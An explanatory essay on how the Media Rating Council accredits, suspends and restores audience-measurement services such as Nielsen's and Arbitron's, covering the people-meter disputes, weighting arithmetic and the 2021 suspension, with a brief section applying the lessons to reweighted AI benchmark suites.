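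HispanicAd's *Nielsen to lose MRC accreditation in hiatus period for National Television Service* (2021) gives the MRC's account of its hiatus rules at the time. A hiatus lasts up to six months, and the firm can ask for a second six. The service is unaccredited throughout, and if the firm hasn't returned to the audit process by the end, the board formally revokes accreditation. The MRC can also refuse a request. When Nielsen asked for a hiatus for its national television service in August 2021, the board suspended the service's accreditation instead.

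The MRC can suspend accreditation only if it has documented a material breach of the standards or an operational problem that has harmed the service. It must also warn the firm 30 days in advance that suspension is possible, according to Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services*. A firm can ask for a hearing to dispute a denial, suspension or revocation.

The board accredits Nielsen's radio ratings separately in each market. Panel members carry a meter that detects which stations they hear, and Nielsen sells the results city by city. In late 2024 the board continued accreditation in 28 markets, denied it in every market then unaccredited, and granted Houston a hiatus. *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets* (Coats, 2026) reports that the board revoked accreditation in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville in September 2026.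 *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets* (Jacobson, 2026) adds that it denied accreditation in 18 other markets during the same quarter.

An advertiser can therefore buy the same service from the same firm in two cities and get accredited ratings in only one of them. This makes sense if the quality of the panels varies between cities. When the MRC was reviewing the meters in 2009, its committee's evidence included how many panel members aged 18 to 34 supplied usable data on an average day. Even if the device works equally well everywhere, its ratings will be unreliable in a city where young panel members don't carry it.

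The MRC rarely explains such decisions in public. It gave no reason when it revoked accreditation for seven of Nielsen's radio diary markets in 2025, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*. Advertisers outside the MRC therefore didn't learn what had gone wrong or how serious the problem was.

Digital accreditations can be narrower still. In April 2026 the MRC extended its accreditation of DoubleVerify, which checks where advertisements appear, to Hebrew, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and Telugu at the level of websites and mobile apps, and to French for connected televisions. Products like these make up much of the roughly 110 now accredited. The MRC's work has grown a good deal since 2008, when firms submitted just over fifty products for accreditation, though products submitted and products accredited aren't quite the same count.

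The MRC also has rules on how firms may describe such narrow approvals. *Policy for Accreditation Representations by MRC-Accredited Services* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2024) tells firms to be clear about what their accreditation covers and, in some cases, what it leaves out. Firms should send publicity to the MRC at least a week ahead. They may not advertise a pending accreditation or comment on a competitor's status, and they must treat a suspended service or one on hiatus as unaccredited. The MRC now publishes the accreditation letters, so a customer can compare a firm's advertising with the decision.

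### What the MRC can make a firm do

The MRC can require changes as a condition of accreditation, but it can't fine a firm or stop it from selling ratings. Under its code of conduct, firms may offer unaccredited products, and anyone, including MRC members, may buy them. If a firm wilfully or repeatedly breaks the code, the board can suspend it from the MRC process, announce publicly that it has not complied, or take other disciplinary action. In extreme cases the board can refer the matter to a federal agency.

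Suspension from the accreditation process is a strange penalty, because a firm can leave whenever it likes. VideoAmp stopped its audit in 2026 and said it would reconsider in 2027, according to Daily Research News Online's *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026). In the same quarter, Nielsen withdrew one of its newer products, Nielsen One Ads, pending new methods.

The main pressure on ratings firms to win accreditation comes from their customers. Buyers and sellers of advertising often write accreditation into their contracts, so a firm without it may find its numbers harder to sell. Customers who belong to the Media Rating Council (MRC) also know more about a service's faults than other customers do. The MRC's *Benefits of Membership* page lists access to the audit reports, meetings with ratings firms about weaknesses in their services, and a say in the changes that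 the MRC requires. Members who have read about a panel's faults in detail are well placed to demand fixes when their contracts come up for renewal.

This works less well when customers have no good alternative. In 2004 the MRC denied accreditation to Nielsen's new local television meters, and Nielsen introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer anyway.

### Replacing one service with another

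The MRC began work on its voluntary code of conduct in 2006, soon after that dispute, and the board adopted it in December 2008. Much of the code put existing practice into writing. The new part dealt with firms that replace one of their own currencies with a different product.

Before such a firm starts selling the replacement, the code requires it to disclose impact data, which show how the new method changes the results. The firm must also complete an MRC audit and let an MRC committee review the findings. The MRC prefers, but does not require, that the firm use its best efforts to win accreditation before the launch. It also asks the firm to seriously consider keeping the old accredited service running until the new one is accredited.

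Timing could easily cause conflict, since a slow audit would hold up a product and a rushed launch would make the audit pointless. Under the code, the firm should submit the replacement once it has a reasonable chance of accreditation, and early enough to leave time for the audit and review. The MRC and the auditor agree in good faith to finish before the planned launch.

These rules apply mainly to established firms. A product still in development doesn't normally count as a currency, because few people use it yet, but it does if a firm intends it to replace a currency it already sells. The distinction is reasonable because customers can ignore a newcomer's untested ratings and keep using the old ones, whereas a dominant firm that switches methods can leave customers with no other ratings to trade on.

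The proposal also raised an antitrust question because it was an agreement among customers about how a supplier should launch its products. The MRC asked the Justice Department to review it, and in April 2008 the department announced that it would not challenge the proposal. The department thought an audit before launch could reduce the confusion when an untested product replaces a familiar one, and it noted the MRC's assurance that participation would remain voluntary.

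Despite that assurance, the firm still chooses when to launch the replacement. If it has disclosed its impact data and gone through the audit and review in good faith, it can start selling the replacement without breaking the code, even if it fails to win accreditation.

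## What happens when a new method changes who wins?

When a ratings firm changes its method, some of its customers lose money even though viewers haven't changed what they watch. Gale Metzger, a researcher who started his career at Nielsen and later tried to launch a rival to it, wrote "Some win; some lose" in his evidence to the Senate Commerce Committee (*S. 1372, The FAIR Ratings Act*, 2005). The losers can nearly always find a real flaw to complain about, because every method has flaws. Three American disputes over people meters, which record who is in the audience as well as what is on, show how hard it can be to judge such complaints from outside.

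### The national people meter, 1987

Until 1987, Nielsen built its national ratings from two samples. Meters in one recorded which channel a set was tuned to, and households in the other kept paper diaries of who was watching. The people meter recorded both, because each member of the household pressed a personal button when they started or stopped watching. According to Metzger, Nielsen introduced it only after AGB, a British company, tried to enter the American market with a similar device.

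The big broadcast networks' reported audiences fell, but the fall alone couldn't show whether the new method was better or worse. A better method could easily produce that fall, since people filling in a diary from memory recall a hit network series more readily than twenty minutes of a cable channel. A worse one could also produce it, because panel members who get tired of pressing buttons drop out of the ratings while they are still watching.

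Nielsen's customers commissioned an outside review from Metzger's firm, Statistical Research Inc. In 1987 and 1988, the firm examined the sampling, data processing and hardware, and interviewed people who had left the panel. It published about 600 pages, which anyone could read. It recommended that Nielsen define its procedures, keep researching its methods and involve its customers more. Nielsen called the work "an outstanding effort", and the MRC accredited the national service in the late 1980s.

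Metzger says the networks later became frustrated because Nielsen hadn't acted on the recommendations. Nielsen also refused to extend the legal protection it had given his firm for the review, which made further reviews riskier. Metzger had a commercial interest in telling the story this way. Still, the dispute stayed within the industry, and nobody asked Congress for a law.

### Local people meters, 2004

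In the largest cities, Nielsen kept combining set meters with diaries for local ratings. Advertisers wanted people meters there too, so they could learn by the next day who had seen a commercial. Nielsen began with Boston. The MRC first denied accreditation, then granted it in the autumn of 2002, about nine months after the first audit, when Nielsen had made the changes the MRC asked for. The MRC's television committee then made the unusual recommendation that Nielsen get accreditation in each new city before selling people-meter ratings there.

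Nielsen launched the service in each city without waiting for accreditation. In New York, the committee voted on 27 May 2004 to withhold accreditation, and Nielsen launched the service a week later. Nielsen launched it in Los Angeles in July, before the committee had voted, and in Chicago in August, before the MRC's audit was complete. The committee withheld accreditation in New York again on 26 August. It granted conditional accreditation there on 29 October, after Nielsen had produced a credible plan for classifying households by race and had reduced the number of homes with unusable data. The services in Los Angeles and Chicago already had conditional accreditation by then.

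Conditional accreditation was new. Ivie, the MRC's director, told senators that the committee wanted to recognise a better type of measurement while warning customers that Nielsen still had problems to fix. A conditional decision was probably more useful than a plain yes or no, but it was easy to misunderstand. At the 2005 hearing, nine months after the decision, a broadcaster who supported stricter rules and an advertising buyer who opposed them both described New York as unaccredited.

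Nielsen gave its own account of the New York audit after part of it leaked. According to that account, reproduced in HispanicAd's *Nielsen & Local People Meters*, the service failed to comply in four of about 85 areas. Auditors found a discrepancy over race in two of the 30 homes they checked. In one, a woman had described herself as Black, but her husband told the auditors she was "Other/Pacific Islander". With two errors in 30, the true error rate could be from about 1 to 22 percent, so the check was too small to show whether misclassification was rare or common.

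The larger argument was about faults. A home faults when its data look unreliable, for example because somebody has unplugged the meter, or because the set is changing channels but nobody has pressed a button. Nielsen normally leaves the home out of that day's ratings. In the weeks before the New York launch, the fault rate among Black households reached 25 percent at one point, against 16 percent for all households.

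Kathy Crawford of MindShare, a company that buys advertising time, called the complaint about faults a red herring because the old set meters had been worse. She gave the Senate weekly figures for both kinds of meter. The averages below cover 17 weeks from late March to mid-July in each year.

| New York sample | Fault rate with set meters, 2004 | Fault rate with local people meters, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
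| All | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Black | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 12.6% |

Her figures make it hard to argue that the new meters were worse overall, although they compare different years and Nielsen was working to reduce faults by 2005. They can also hide higher fault rates within smaller groups. Patrick Mullen of Tribune Broadcasting, which owned 26 stations, said that on an average day in one July week the New York ratings left out nearly a third of the Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in the sample. Crawford's figures put that week's fault rates at 13.8 percent for Black homes and 14.9 percent for Hispanic homes. Both could be correct, because young men had much higher fault rates than older people.

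Metzger thought the cause was old equipment rather than anything specific to race. Homes with more people and more television sets faulted more often. About 11 percent of White households had five or more members, compared with 20 percent of Black households and almost 30 percent of Hispanic ones. A meter that worked badly in large households would therefore lose a larger share of minority viewers, even if it worked equally well across races in homes of the same size.

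### The campaign against the meters

Next TV's *Activists Fault Nielsen Fault Rates* reported that News Corporation's Fox stations lost viewers in the ratings once the new meters arrived. News Corporation backed a coalition called Don't Count Us Out, which said the meters undercounted Black and Latino viewers. The coalition's launch drew civil rights figures including the head of the New York NAACP. Its announcement, carried by HispanicAd, said that a Nielsen test in February 2004 had undercounted audiences for the top programmes among Black and Latino viewers by as much as 25 percent, and that ratings for several programmes had dropped by more than 60 percent compared with the existing system.

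Glover Park Group, a lobbying firm, later advertised its part in the campaign on its website. According to MediaPost's *Real Media Riffs* (2005), the firm said there that News Corporation had hired it to "devise a campaign to fight back" and that it had enlisted community activists across the country. The campaign included protests and advertisements, and it drew so many complaints that Nielsen's phones and email crashed at one point.

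The coalition said it had always been open about the company's money and logistical help. Reporters at the time disagreed. A 2004 column in MediaPost's *Real Media Riffs* noted the irony that a group criticising Nielsen for secrecy was itself unclear about its main backer.

A public campaign against a survey can damage the survey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama*, one industry insider feared that attacks on Nielsen would make Black and Latino households even harder to recruit. Nielsen suggested that the publicity might have made households less cooperative and raised fault rates in April, though it had an obvious reason to say so. It also offered a second explanation, that its field staff had given Black homes lower priority for repair visits because the sample already had plenty of them. The MRC condemned such campaigns by Nielsen's clients,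 and in June 2005 it changed its by-laws to forbid members from funding public campaigns designed to influence whether people take part in surveys.

Minority leaders were divided over the meters. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson endorsed them in September 2004, and the cable channels BET and TV One, which served Black audiences, opposed the later bill to regulate the meters. Daily Research News Online reported that the Tomás Rivera Policy Institute, a Latino research organisation, had found no documented proof that people meters mismeasured Latino viewing, though this does not show that they measured it well.

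In April 2004, Nielsen and Representative Charles Rangel of New York agreed to set up an independent task force. Cardiss Collins, a former congresswoman, chaired the 19-member group. Its March 2005 report made recommendations on sampling, fieldwork, fault rates, diversity, communications and research, including that Nielsen recruit people of colour at a rate above their share of the population (TVWeek, 2005). Nielsen said it would carry out many of the recommendations. It reported that between November 2004 and May 2005 fault rates fell by about 10 percent in New York and 25 percent in Chicago, but rose slightly in Los Angeles.

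The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Select Committee Report* (2005) lists five media groups that together held 21 of the MRC's 92 votes in 2004, compared with eight for advertising agencies. News Corporation had only two. One network researcher told the task force that members now voted for what served their companies instead of what they believed was right as researchers. The MRC had moved to closed ballots, so the task force proposed open, recorded votes.

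The campaign ended in a commercial settlement. After a year of silence, Don't Count Us Out issued a statement applauding a new eight-year ratings contract between Nielsen and News Corporation, according to MediaPost's *Don't Count Us Out Counts Nielsen Back In*. The timing suggests that News Corporation's interests strongly influenced how long the campaign lasted, though this doesn't make its technical claims false.

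### What weighting can repair

Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of a market but only 20 percent of the panel. A station has a rating of 10 with that group and 2 with everybody else. Its true rating is

0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 2 = 4.4

but an unweighted panel gives

0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 2 = 3.6

The station loses 18 percent of its reported audience. A rival with the opposite appeal, rating 2 with the group and 10 with everybody else, has a true rating of 7.6 but a measured rating of 8.4. The same error raises the rival's rating by about 10 percent, so it has no reason to complain.

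Weighting corrects this by making some panel members count for more. Each member of the group gets a weight of 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, and everybody else gets 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. The station's rating returns to 4.4 on average.

Weighting makes the rating less precise, because it now depends more on fewer people. A common rule of thumb for estimating the effect is to divide the sample size by the average squared weight, which is 1.0625 here. A weighted panel of 1,000 is then about as precise as an unweighted panel of 941, which seems like a small loss.

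This station's rating is less precise than the rule suggests, because most of its audience belongs to the group with too few panel members. Applying the sampling formula separately to each group gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.25 for a panel that matched the market. For this station, the weighted panel of 1,000 is only as precise as a balanced panel of about 775. The stations that most need weighting therefore get the least precise ratings. Recruiting extra members of the group, as the task force recommended, reduces that problem, and the firm can then weight them down to their proper share.

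Weighting also assumes that the people counted resemble the missing people in the same group. Ivie told the senators homes that fault a lot watch more television than homes that don't. Suppose the group members who remain in the panel watch less than the rest, and give the station a rating of 7 instead of 10. The weighted rating is then 0.30 × 7 + 0.70 × 2, or 3.5, slightly below the unweighted figure that caused the original complaint, even though the panel now appears to match the population perfectly.

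Crawford argued that because Nielsen weighted every group to its share of the population, faults didn't cause undercounting. The example shows why this doesn't follow. Metzger favoured judicious weighting, but compared weighting to new paint over old wood, since the households that didn't respond are still missing.

### Should accreditation be compulsory?

Senator Conrad Burns of Montana, a former broadcaster, held a hearing on the local meters in July 2004 and told the industry to work things out. A year later he held another, on his FAIR Ratings bill, which would have required MRC accreditation before a firm could sell a new ratings service. Burns stressed that no government agency would be involved. By then Nielsen had also launched the meters in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Washington without a prior audit.

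Philip Napoli, a scholar of media policy, had examined how audience measurement affects the public in his work on the local people meter. Ratings determine which programmes stay on air, so an error in counting minority audiences can reduce the choice of programmes aimed at them. On this view, lawmakers who care about diversity in broadcasting have a reason to care about measurement, even when the dispute is between two companies. Burns made a similar point when he opened the hearing.

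Supporters of the bill based their case mainly on Nielsen's market power. Mullen said his company had no other supplier. Tribune and 17 other broadcasters had asked Nielsen to delay the Philadelphia and Washington launches, but Nielsen refused and also turned down mediation. Metzger argued that Nielsen answered to no one if it didn't answer to the MRC. He denied that compulsory accreditation would keep out competitors, saying that with a few salespeople against Nielsen's 200, he would have wanted accreditation as quickly as possible to show customers that his product was sound.

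Nielsen's chief executive, Susan Whiting, replied that the process could take a year or more, during which a new service would earn nothing. Ivie confirmed that one service from another firm had spent almost a decade in the audit process without full accreditation. He said that the audits were short and that most of the time went into fixing the problems they uncovered. But he also said that the MRC never accredits a service before seeing it in operation. Under the bill, an entrant would have had to recruit and run a full panel before selling anything.

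Crawford raised a different objection, that delay would keep the older, less accurate ratings in use. Compulsory accreditation treats the existing method as the safe choice, but in New York that method had higher fault rates. She also distrusted the voters, because a broadcaster whose ratings were about to fall could use its MRC vote to delay the new meters. The bill would have made that vote a legally binding veto.

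Ivie wanted an audit and published comparisons before any launch, so that customers knew what they were buying, but he did not ask for the bill and opposed a blanket ban on unaccredited products. This middle position seems the most defensible because it would have exposed the faults in New York without giving the losing stations power to stop the meters.

It is also roughly where the industry ended up. The bill did not become law, but the MRC added pre-launch audits to its voluntary code. Whiting told the hearing that Nielsen would have audits done in the next three cities before launching there. Mullen pointed out that Nielsen had announced this just after it launched in Philadelphia and Washington. Metzger thought the bill did much to speed up agreement on the code.

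### Portable meters for radio

Arbitron, which then dominated American radio ratings, had long relied on paper diaries in which people recorded a week's listening. Its Portable People Meter, which panel members carried all day, detected inaudible codes in the broadcasts, so it picked up brief and forgotten listening that a diary would miss. It also recorded less listening to favourite stations, because people tended to overstate in their diaries how long they had listened to them.

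Ratings fell at many stations, and owners of stations that served Black and Hispanic listeners complained of particularly steep falls. They said Arbitron's panels had too few young and minority members who supplied usable data. In most cities Arbitron recruited by telephone, which at the time could easily miss households with only mobile phones. Those households were more often young, Black or Hispanic.

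The MRC's decisions give the complaint some support. A status list attached to Ivie's 2009 testimony covers 23 markets where Arbitron was selling the meter ratings by that December, and only Houston and Riverside, California, had accreditation. The MRC accredited the Houston ratings in January 2007, before the launch. It denied accreditation in Philadelphia in 2007, after Arbitron had started selling the ratings there. It also denied accreditation in New York that November, but Arbitron launched the ratings there the following September.

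The different outcomes suggest that accreditation depended on the panels rather than the device. Houston was the only market where Arbitron drew its sample from addresses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Riverside recruited by telephone and also won accreditation. Arbitron stopped publishing diary ratings in nearly all of these markets before the replacement was accredited, so customers could no longer compare the new figures with the old ones.

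State officials pressed Arbitron for changes that the MRC had no power to compel. In October 2008 the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey sued Arbitron, and it settled with both in January 2009. Arbitron agreed to recruit more homes without landlines, draw more of its sample from addresses, disclose more about its panels and make reasonable efforts to win accreditation in New York. It also agreed to pay for a study of whether people who refused to join the New York panel differed from those who joined. Maryland reached its own agreement with Arbitron in February 2009, and Florida sued in July.

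The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry in May 2009, partly to determine whether it had any authority over a ratings firm. The inquiry produced no rules. Napoli, who also wrote about the portable meter, described this area of law as unsettled, including whether ratings are constitutionally protected speech.

At the House oversight committee's hearing in December 2009, Ivie argued that the MRC should keep the central role, although New York and Philadelphia were still unaccredited after three audits each. Under a settlement reached in April 2010, Arbitron made further changes to its recruitment and the minority broadcasters ended their opposition. The portable meter remained the standard for large radio markets throughout.

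### Telling a sound complaint from a loser's complaint

A party's motive is a poor guide to whether its claims are true. News Corporation wanted its ratings back, but auditors did find problems in New York. The MRC also agreed with Nielsen that the meters were better than the diaries, even though Nielsen had a new service to sell. It is more useful to ask how the alleged flaw would change the numbers if it were real.

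One check is whether the flaw is big enough to explain the change in ratings. In the weighting example, the group's share of the panel was a third too small. A station could lose at most a third of its rating from that error, and only if nobody outside the group watched it. An error of that size could explain the 25 percent falls that Don't Count Us Out reported, but not falls of more than 60 percent.

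The fault rates in New York suggest a smaller effect. If 25 percent of Black homes drop out and 16 percent of all homes do, Black homes' share of the panel shrinks by about 11 percent, before any weighting. Nielsen said it had installed enough extra Black homes to make up for this. The loss could still be larger for a programme popular with heavy viewers or young men, who were more likely to be missing from the data. Small samples and errors in the old diaries could explain part of the remaining difference.

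If the alleged flaw is real, it should also hurt others who have not complained. If the meters simply missed Black viewers, cable channels with Black audiences should have lost ratings along with the Fox stations. Nielsen said the meters were picking up more cable viewing. If BET's ratings rose while the Fox stations' ratings fell, that would count against the coalition. BET's opposition to the bill fits Nielsen's explanation, but ratings for the same homes under both methods would be much better evidence.

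Crawford asked whether broadcasters had objected to high fault rates when the old system favoured them. Her question exposes selective outrage, but it doesn't settle the technical point, because faults in people meter homes and unreturned diaries can have different causes. Ivie argued that faults were directly linked to heavy viewing, while people might not return a diary because they were busy or couldn't read well.

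The best evidence comes from a third measurement that neither side controls. From about 1970, Metzger's firm telephoned people and asked what they were watching at that moment. Its counts of sets in use closely matched Nielsen's, but it consistently found more young viewers and fewer older ones than Nielsen did. That survey would have independently supported a complaint about missing young people. Nielsen also used to run separate local and national samples, which customers could compare. Metzger warned that this check would disappear as Nielsen merged the local people meter homes into the national panel.

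### When a new test reorders AI developers

An AI evaluator can change which developer leads by reweighting its tests, even if no model changes. Suppose a test suite is 70 percent software tasks and 30 percent science tasks. Developer A's model passes 80 percent of the software tasks and 50 percent of the science tasks, for an overall score of 71. Developer B's model passes 65 percent of the software tasks and 75 percent of the science tasks, for a score of 68. If the evaluator weights the two categories equally, A scores 65 and B scores 70.

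A will probably say that the new suite contains too much science. Without a census of AI tasks, nobody can show which mix of tasks is correct. The evaluator can at least publish a separate score for each kind of task, so that customers can apply their own weights. It should also set its own weights before it sees the results, or B's lead will look like the evaluator's choice.

Running both suites on the same models for a time would provide the kind of comparison that was missing in Nielsen's case. If A falls only when the mix of tasks changes, the dispute is about what the test should measure. If A falls on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, its earlier score may have been too high, perhaps because the old tasks had leaked into its training data. In that case, A would be like a network that had benefited from diary keepers' memories. It would suffer a real loss but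 have no good claim to its old score.

Dropped runs deserve the same suspicion as faults. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes 60, fails 20, and loses 20 to crashes in the testing software. It scores 75 percent if the evaluator excludes the crashes and 60 percent if the evaluator counts them as failures. Excluding them is fair if they happen at random. But if long, difficult tasks crash more often, excluding them gives the model too much credit, and reweighting the remaining tasks by subject won't fix that.

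A developer that blames the testing software should have to name the tasks affected and the other models that should have the same problem. The evaluator, or preferably an outsider, can then fix the fault and rerun those tasks. If a rival model that uses tools the same way also improves, the complaint was probably valid. If only the complaining developer's model improves, the fix may have been tailored to it.

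Cable channels and advertisers defended the local meters, but a new safety test may have no such defenders. If a stricter test lowered every developer's score, all of them might object, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the test was wrong.

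## What does losing accreditation do to a dominant firm?

Nielsen's national television ratings lost their accreditation in September 2021 and regained it 19 months later. During that time, most national television advertising was still bought and sold using them. Nielsen also fixed much of what the MRC had objected to, so people can cite this case to argue either that the sanction works or that it has no force. The order of events helps decide between these views, because some of the repairs began before the MRC acted.

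### The pandemic undercount

Field staff visit panel homes to repair meters and check that every television is connected. When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, Nielsen largely stopped these visits, cut back on recruiting new homes, and let existing ones stay in the panel past the usual limit. A home with a broken meter can look like a home where nobody is watching, which lowers the ratings.

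The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), which represents television networks and other sellers of advertising, complained publicly in the spring of 2021. Its head, Sean Cunningham, said the panel had shrunk from 36,975 homes to 29,456, according to Next TV's *Networks, Distributors Blast Nielsen For COVID Response That Caused Plunge In TV*. He also said reported television use had fallen by about a quarter between March 2020 and March 2021. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since lockdowns began in March 2020 and gave people an unusual reason to watch.

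VAB (2021) counted another 9,400 "impaired" homes, which Nielsen started to fix in late March. Added to the 29,456, they make about 38,900, which roughly fits the panel sizes Nielsen reported later that year. So Nielsen probably still had most of the homes and had not lost a fifth of its panel, but many homes had stopped supplying usable data.

The MRC's estimate of the damage was much smaller than Cunningham's. In May 2021 it said that Nielsen had understated total television use among people aged 18 to 49 by approximately 2 to 6 percent in February (Radio & Television Business Report, *Nielsen Shares With MRC Confirmed Audience Estimate 'Understatement'*, 2021). The estimate came from Nielsen's own analysis, which removed suspect homes and recalculated the ratings but could not measure the effect of the cuts in recruitment.

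Nielsen pointed out that 93 percent of the recalculated ratings for commercials were within 0.02 points of the originals. This figure is compatible with the MRC's, because many programmes have very low ratings in this age group. For a programme with a rating of 0.40, a difference of 0.02 points is 5 percent of the audience.

An error of this size matters because networks guarantee advertisers an audience. If a network promises 100 million impressions, each of which is one person seeing the advertisement once, and the ratings miss 6 percent of viewers, the network has to deliver about 106.4 million real impressions before the count reaches 100 million. It isn't paid for the extra 6.4 million.

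The VAB later used the MRC's percentages as adjustment factors to calculate how many impressions sellers had lost. The MRC objected in its *MRC Statement on VAB's "Behind Billions of Lost TV Impressions" Report (Amended)* (2022) that the percentages applied only to February 2021, which it had chosen because it believed the problems were at their worst that month.

### The suspension

In July 2021 the VAB asked the MRC to revoke the accreditation of Nielsen's national service. The VAB's *MRC Votes to Suspend Nielsen's National and Local Market Accreditation* lists what the VAB wanted before any accreditation was restored, including independent verification and full disclosure to all Nielsen subscribers.

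Each spring and summer, networks sell much of the coming season's advertising in a round of deals called the upfront. An unnamed executive quoted in AdExchanger's *Nielsen's Shaky MRC Accreditation Could Accelerate Use Of Alt Currencies* said that networks had used the low ratings to win record price increases, and attacked Nielsen only once the upfront was over. The dates support only part of this claim. The VAB was already complaining in April, before the upfront, but it did not ask for revocation until July. By then, the networks had recovered some of their losses by charging more for each viewer that Nielsen did count.

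On 11 August Nielsen asked for a hiatus from accreditation. Ivie replied in the Media Rating Council's *MRC Statement on Accreditation Status of Nielsen's National Television Service* (2021) that the service had "deep-rooted, ongoing performance issues", many of which began before the pandemic. The board voted to suspend the service's accreditation instead.

The vote also covered Nielsen's local television ratings, which had been on hiatus since January. Nielsen was about to add broadband-only homes to its local panels. These homes watch television over the internet and have no pay-TV subscription or antenna. The board doubted that Nielsen could add them properly yet, according to the MRC statement reprinted by Digital TV News. Nielsen had acknowledged that leaving them out created a gap and a bias, S&P Global reported.

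Another error emerged in December. The VAB's *Behind Billions of Lost TV Impressions* (2022) explains that Nielsen had added viewing in places such as bars to its national ratings in September 2020, but for sixteen months had left out such viewing by people from broadband-only homes. The VAB estimated that sellers lost $700 million in revenue. Nielsen neither confirmed nor contested the revenue figures, according to Fortune (2022). Its chief executive, David Kenny, told the magazine that the company "should have been more humble".

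### Trading without accreditation

In a letter to clients, *MRC Update* (Kenny, 2021), Nielsen promised data that the market could "continue to trade on with confidence". S&P Global found that most deals in the 2022 upfront, the first after the suspension, were still based on Nielsen's data. An agency executive told Digiday that Nielsen's share of upfront money might fall from 100 percent to 90, while 30 to 40 percent of clients would try out other firms' measurements alongside Nielsen's.

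The shift looks much larger in a survey by the VAB, which counted companies rather than money. It found that 85 percent of networks had used new measurement in that upfront, according to MediaPost's *VAB Finds 85% Of TV Networks Using New Measurement* (2022). A network could qualify with a few trial campaigns, and the survey covered only members of the VAB's own measurement task force. Buyers were less eager to move. Next TV's *Buyers Are Sticking With Nielsen* (2022), a column based on conversations with 200 advertisers, said they overwhelmingly expected Nielsen to remain their primary currency.

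Nielsen's finances show little damage either. In the last quarter of 2021, the first full quarter of the suspension, its measurement revenue rose 3.7 percent to $647 million, according to Media Confidential's *Nielsen Reports Full Year Revenue* (2022). This is weak evidence, because customers on multiyear contracts can't leave within a quarter, and the total includes products the suspension didn't affect. In the spring of 2022, investors agreed to buy the company for $16 billion including debt, S&P Global reported, though they may have expected the MRC to restore accreditation.

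The suspension did remove one of Nielsen's advantages. Marketing Brew's *With no third-party accredited measurement, this year's upfront is a testing bonanza* (2022) observed that nobody could require accreditation anymore. No major national service had it, so rivals without accreditation competed with Nielsen on equal terms. Nielsen regained the advantage just before the 2023 upfront. Next TV's *Nielsen's National TV Ratings Service Regains Accreditation from MRC* noted that Nielsen would again have the only major accredited service.

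Ivie had expected the sanction to hurt the market as well as Nielsen. AdExchanger's *An Update On Nielsen's Reaccreditation Journey And What's Next For The MRC* reports that late in 2021 he called removing accreditation "very, very hard" because it devalues the currency and could destabilise trading. But trading stayed fairly stable, largely because customers ignored the loss of accreditation when they had to agree on a price.

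### How Nielsen regained accreditation

Nielsen had been adding homes to its panel since March 2021. It said it had added 2,500 by September and aimed for 41,600 by early 2022 and 15 percent more by mid-2023. It also set up ways to recruit and monitor homes remotely, and admitted that it had been too slow to tell clients about the panel's problems.

More than a year into the suspension, the MRC's audit committee decided to keep it in place. An MRC official acknowledged "significant progress", but the MRC would give Nielsen a list of areas to improve and a timetable, according to eMarketer's *Nielsen's Media Rating Council suspension isn't the only threat to its TV*.

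The board restored the national service's accreditation on 17 April 2023. In Media Rating Council's *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023), Ivie said the audit had shown that Nielsen's repairs to the panel had worked. Two of Nielsen's promises were "especially critical" to the decision: to keep checking and improving its estimates of how many homes were broadband-only, and to tell users more about the variability of its ratings. The local service's accreditation stayed suspended, and the MRC had not yet accredited Nielsen's planned use of set-top box and smart television data.

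Accreditation still mattered to Nielsen after that. Nielsen had planned to add Amazon's own streaming data to its *Thursday Night Football* ratings, but put the plan on hold because the MRC had not approved it, according to Front Office Sports' *Nielsen Backtracks on TNF, Won't Include Amazon Viewing Data*. The change would have pleased two powerful customers, Amazon and the National Football League, but they waited until the MRC approved the data in December 2024.

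### Big Data + Panel

Nielsen's newer national service, Big Data + Panel, combines the panel with records from set-top boxes and smart televisions. The MRC accredited it in January 2025 and soon noticed odd results. In the first half of that year, total-day impressions among people aged 25 to 54 averaged more than 10 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026).

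Part of that fall could have been real, since younger adults have been watching less traditional television for years. The MRC was also concerned because results varied more than before, as did the gap between the panel-only figures and those from the combined service. That gap is better evidence of a measurement problem than the fall, because both sets of figures describe the same weeks of viewing.

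The way the service assigns ages could by itself cause such a fall. If a programme has 100 viewers, 40 of them aged 25 to 54, and Nielsen's model wrongly places four of the 40 in an older group, the programme's reported 25-to-54 audience falls by 10 percent although its total audience has not changed. The MRC did not say how much of the actual fall came from errors like this.

In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that it had to make progress in four areas to keep its accreditation:

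- It had to adopt an independent source for its universe estimates of the viewing technology in people's homes.
- Its model had to assign ages and other traits more accurately.
- It had to simplify its weighting and reduce the standard errors in its reports.
- The panel needed more people from underrepresented groups, such as Hispanic viewers who mainly speak Spanish.

Customers were unhappy too, but they had limited ways to show it. In MediaPost's *JIC Issues Updated Measurement Provider Analysis*, the chairman of VideoAmp, a competitor, spoke of "crisis meetings" between Nielsen and its customers. Yet seven of the largest advertising agencies had recently renewed multiyear deals for Big Data + Panel, according to AdExchanger's *At The Tail End Of Upfronts, Nielsen Finds Itself Back In The*.

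The MRC published its demands on 3 March 2026, almost six months after making them. Its members could have learned of the problems earlier, but advertisers outside the MRC had already bought a season of television without that warning. MediaPost's *MRC Blows Whistle On Nielsen Big Data + Snafu* reported that the MRC had learned of the problems partly from undisclosed sources, but the MRC's statement describes its sources in general terms, as its audit work, its reviews of changes Nielsen proposed, and feedback from members.

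By March, Nielsen had begun using an independent survey for its universe estimates, which the MRC had audited and accredited separately. Nielsen had also improved the panel's balance, though the MRC wanted further improvement. Nielsen planned to change the model and the weighting in April, and the MRC warned that it would decide what to do next if those changes were delayed.

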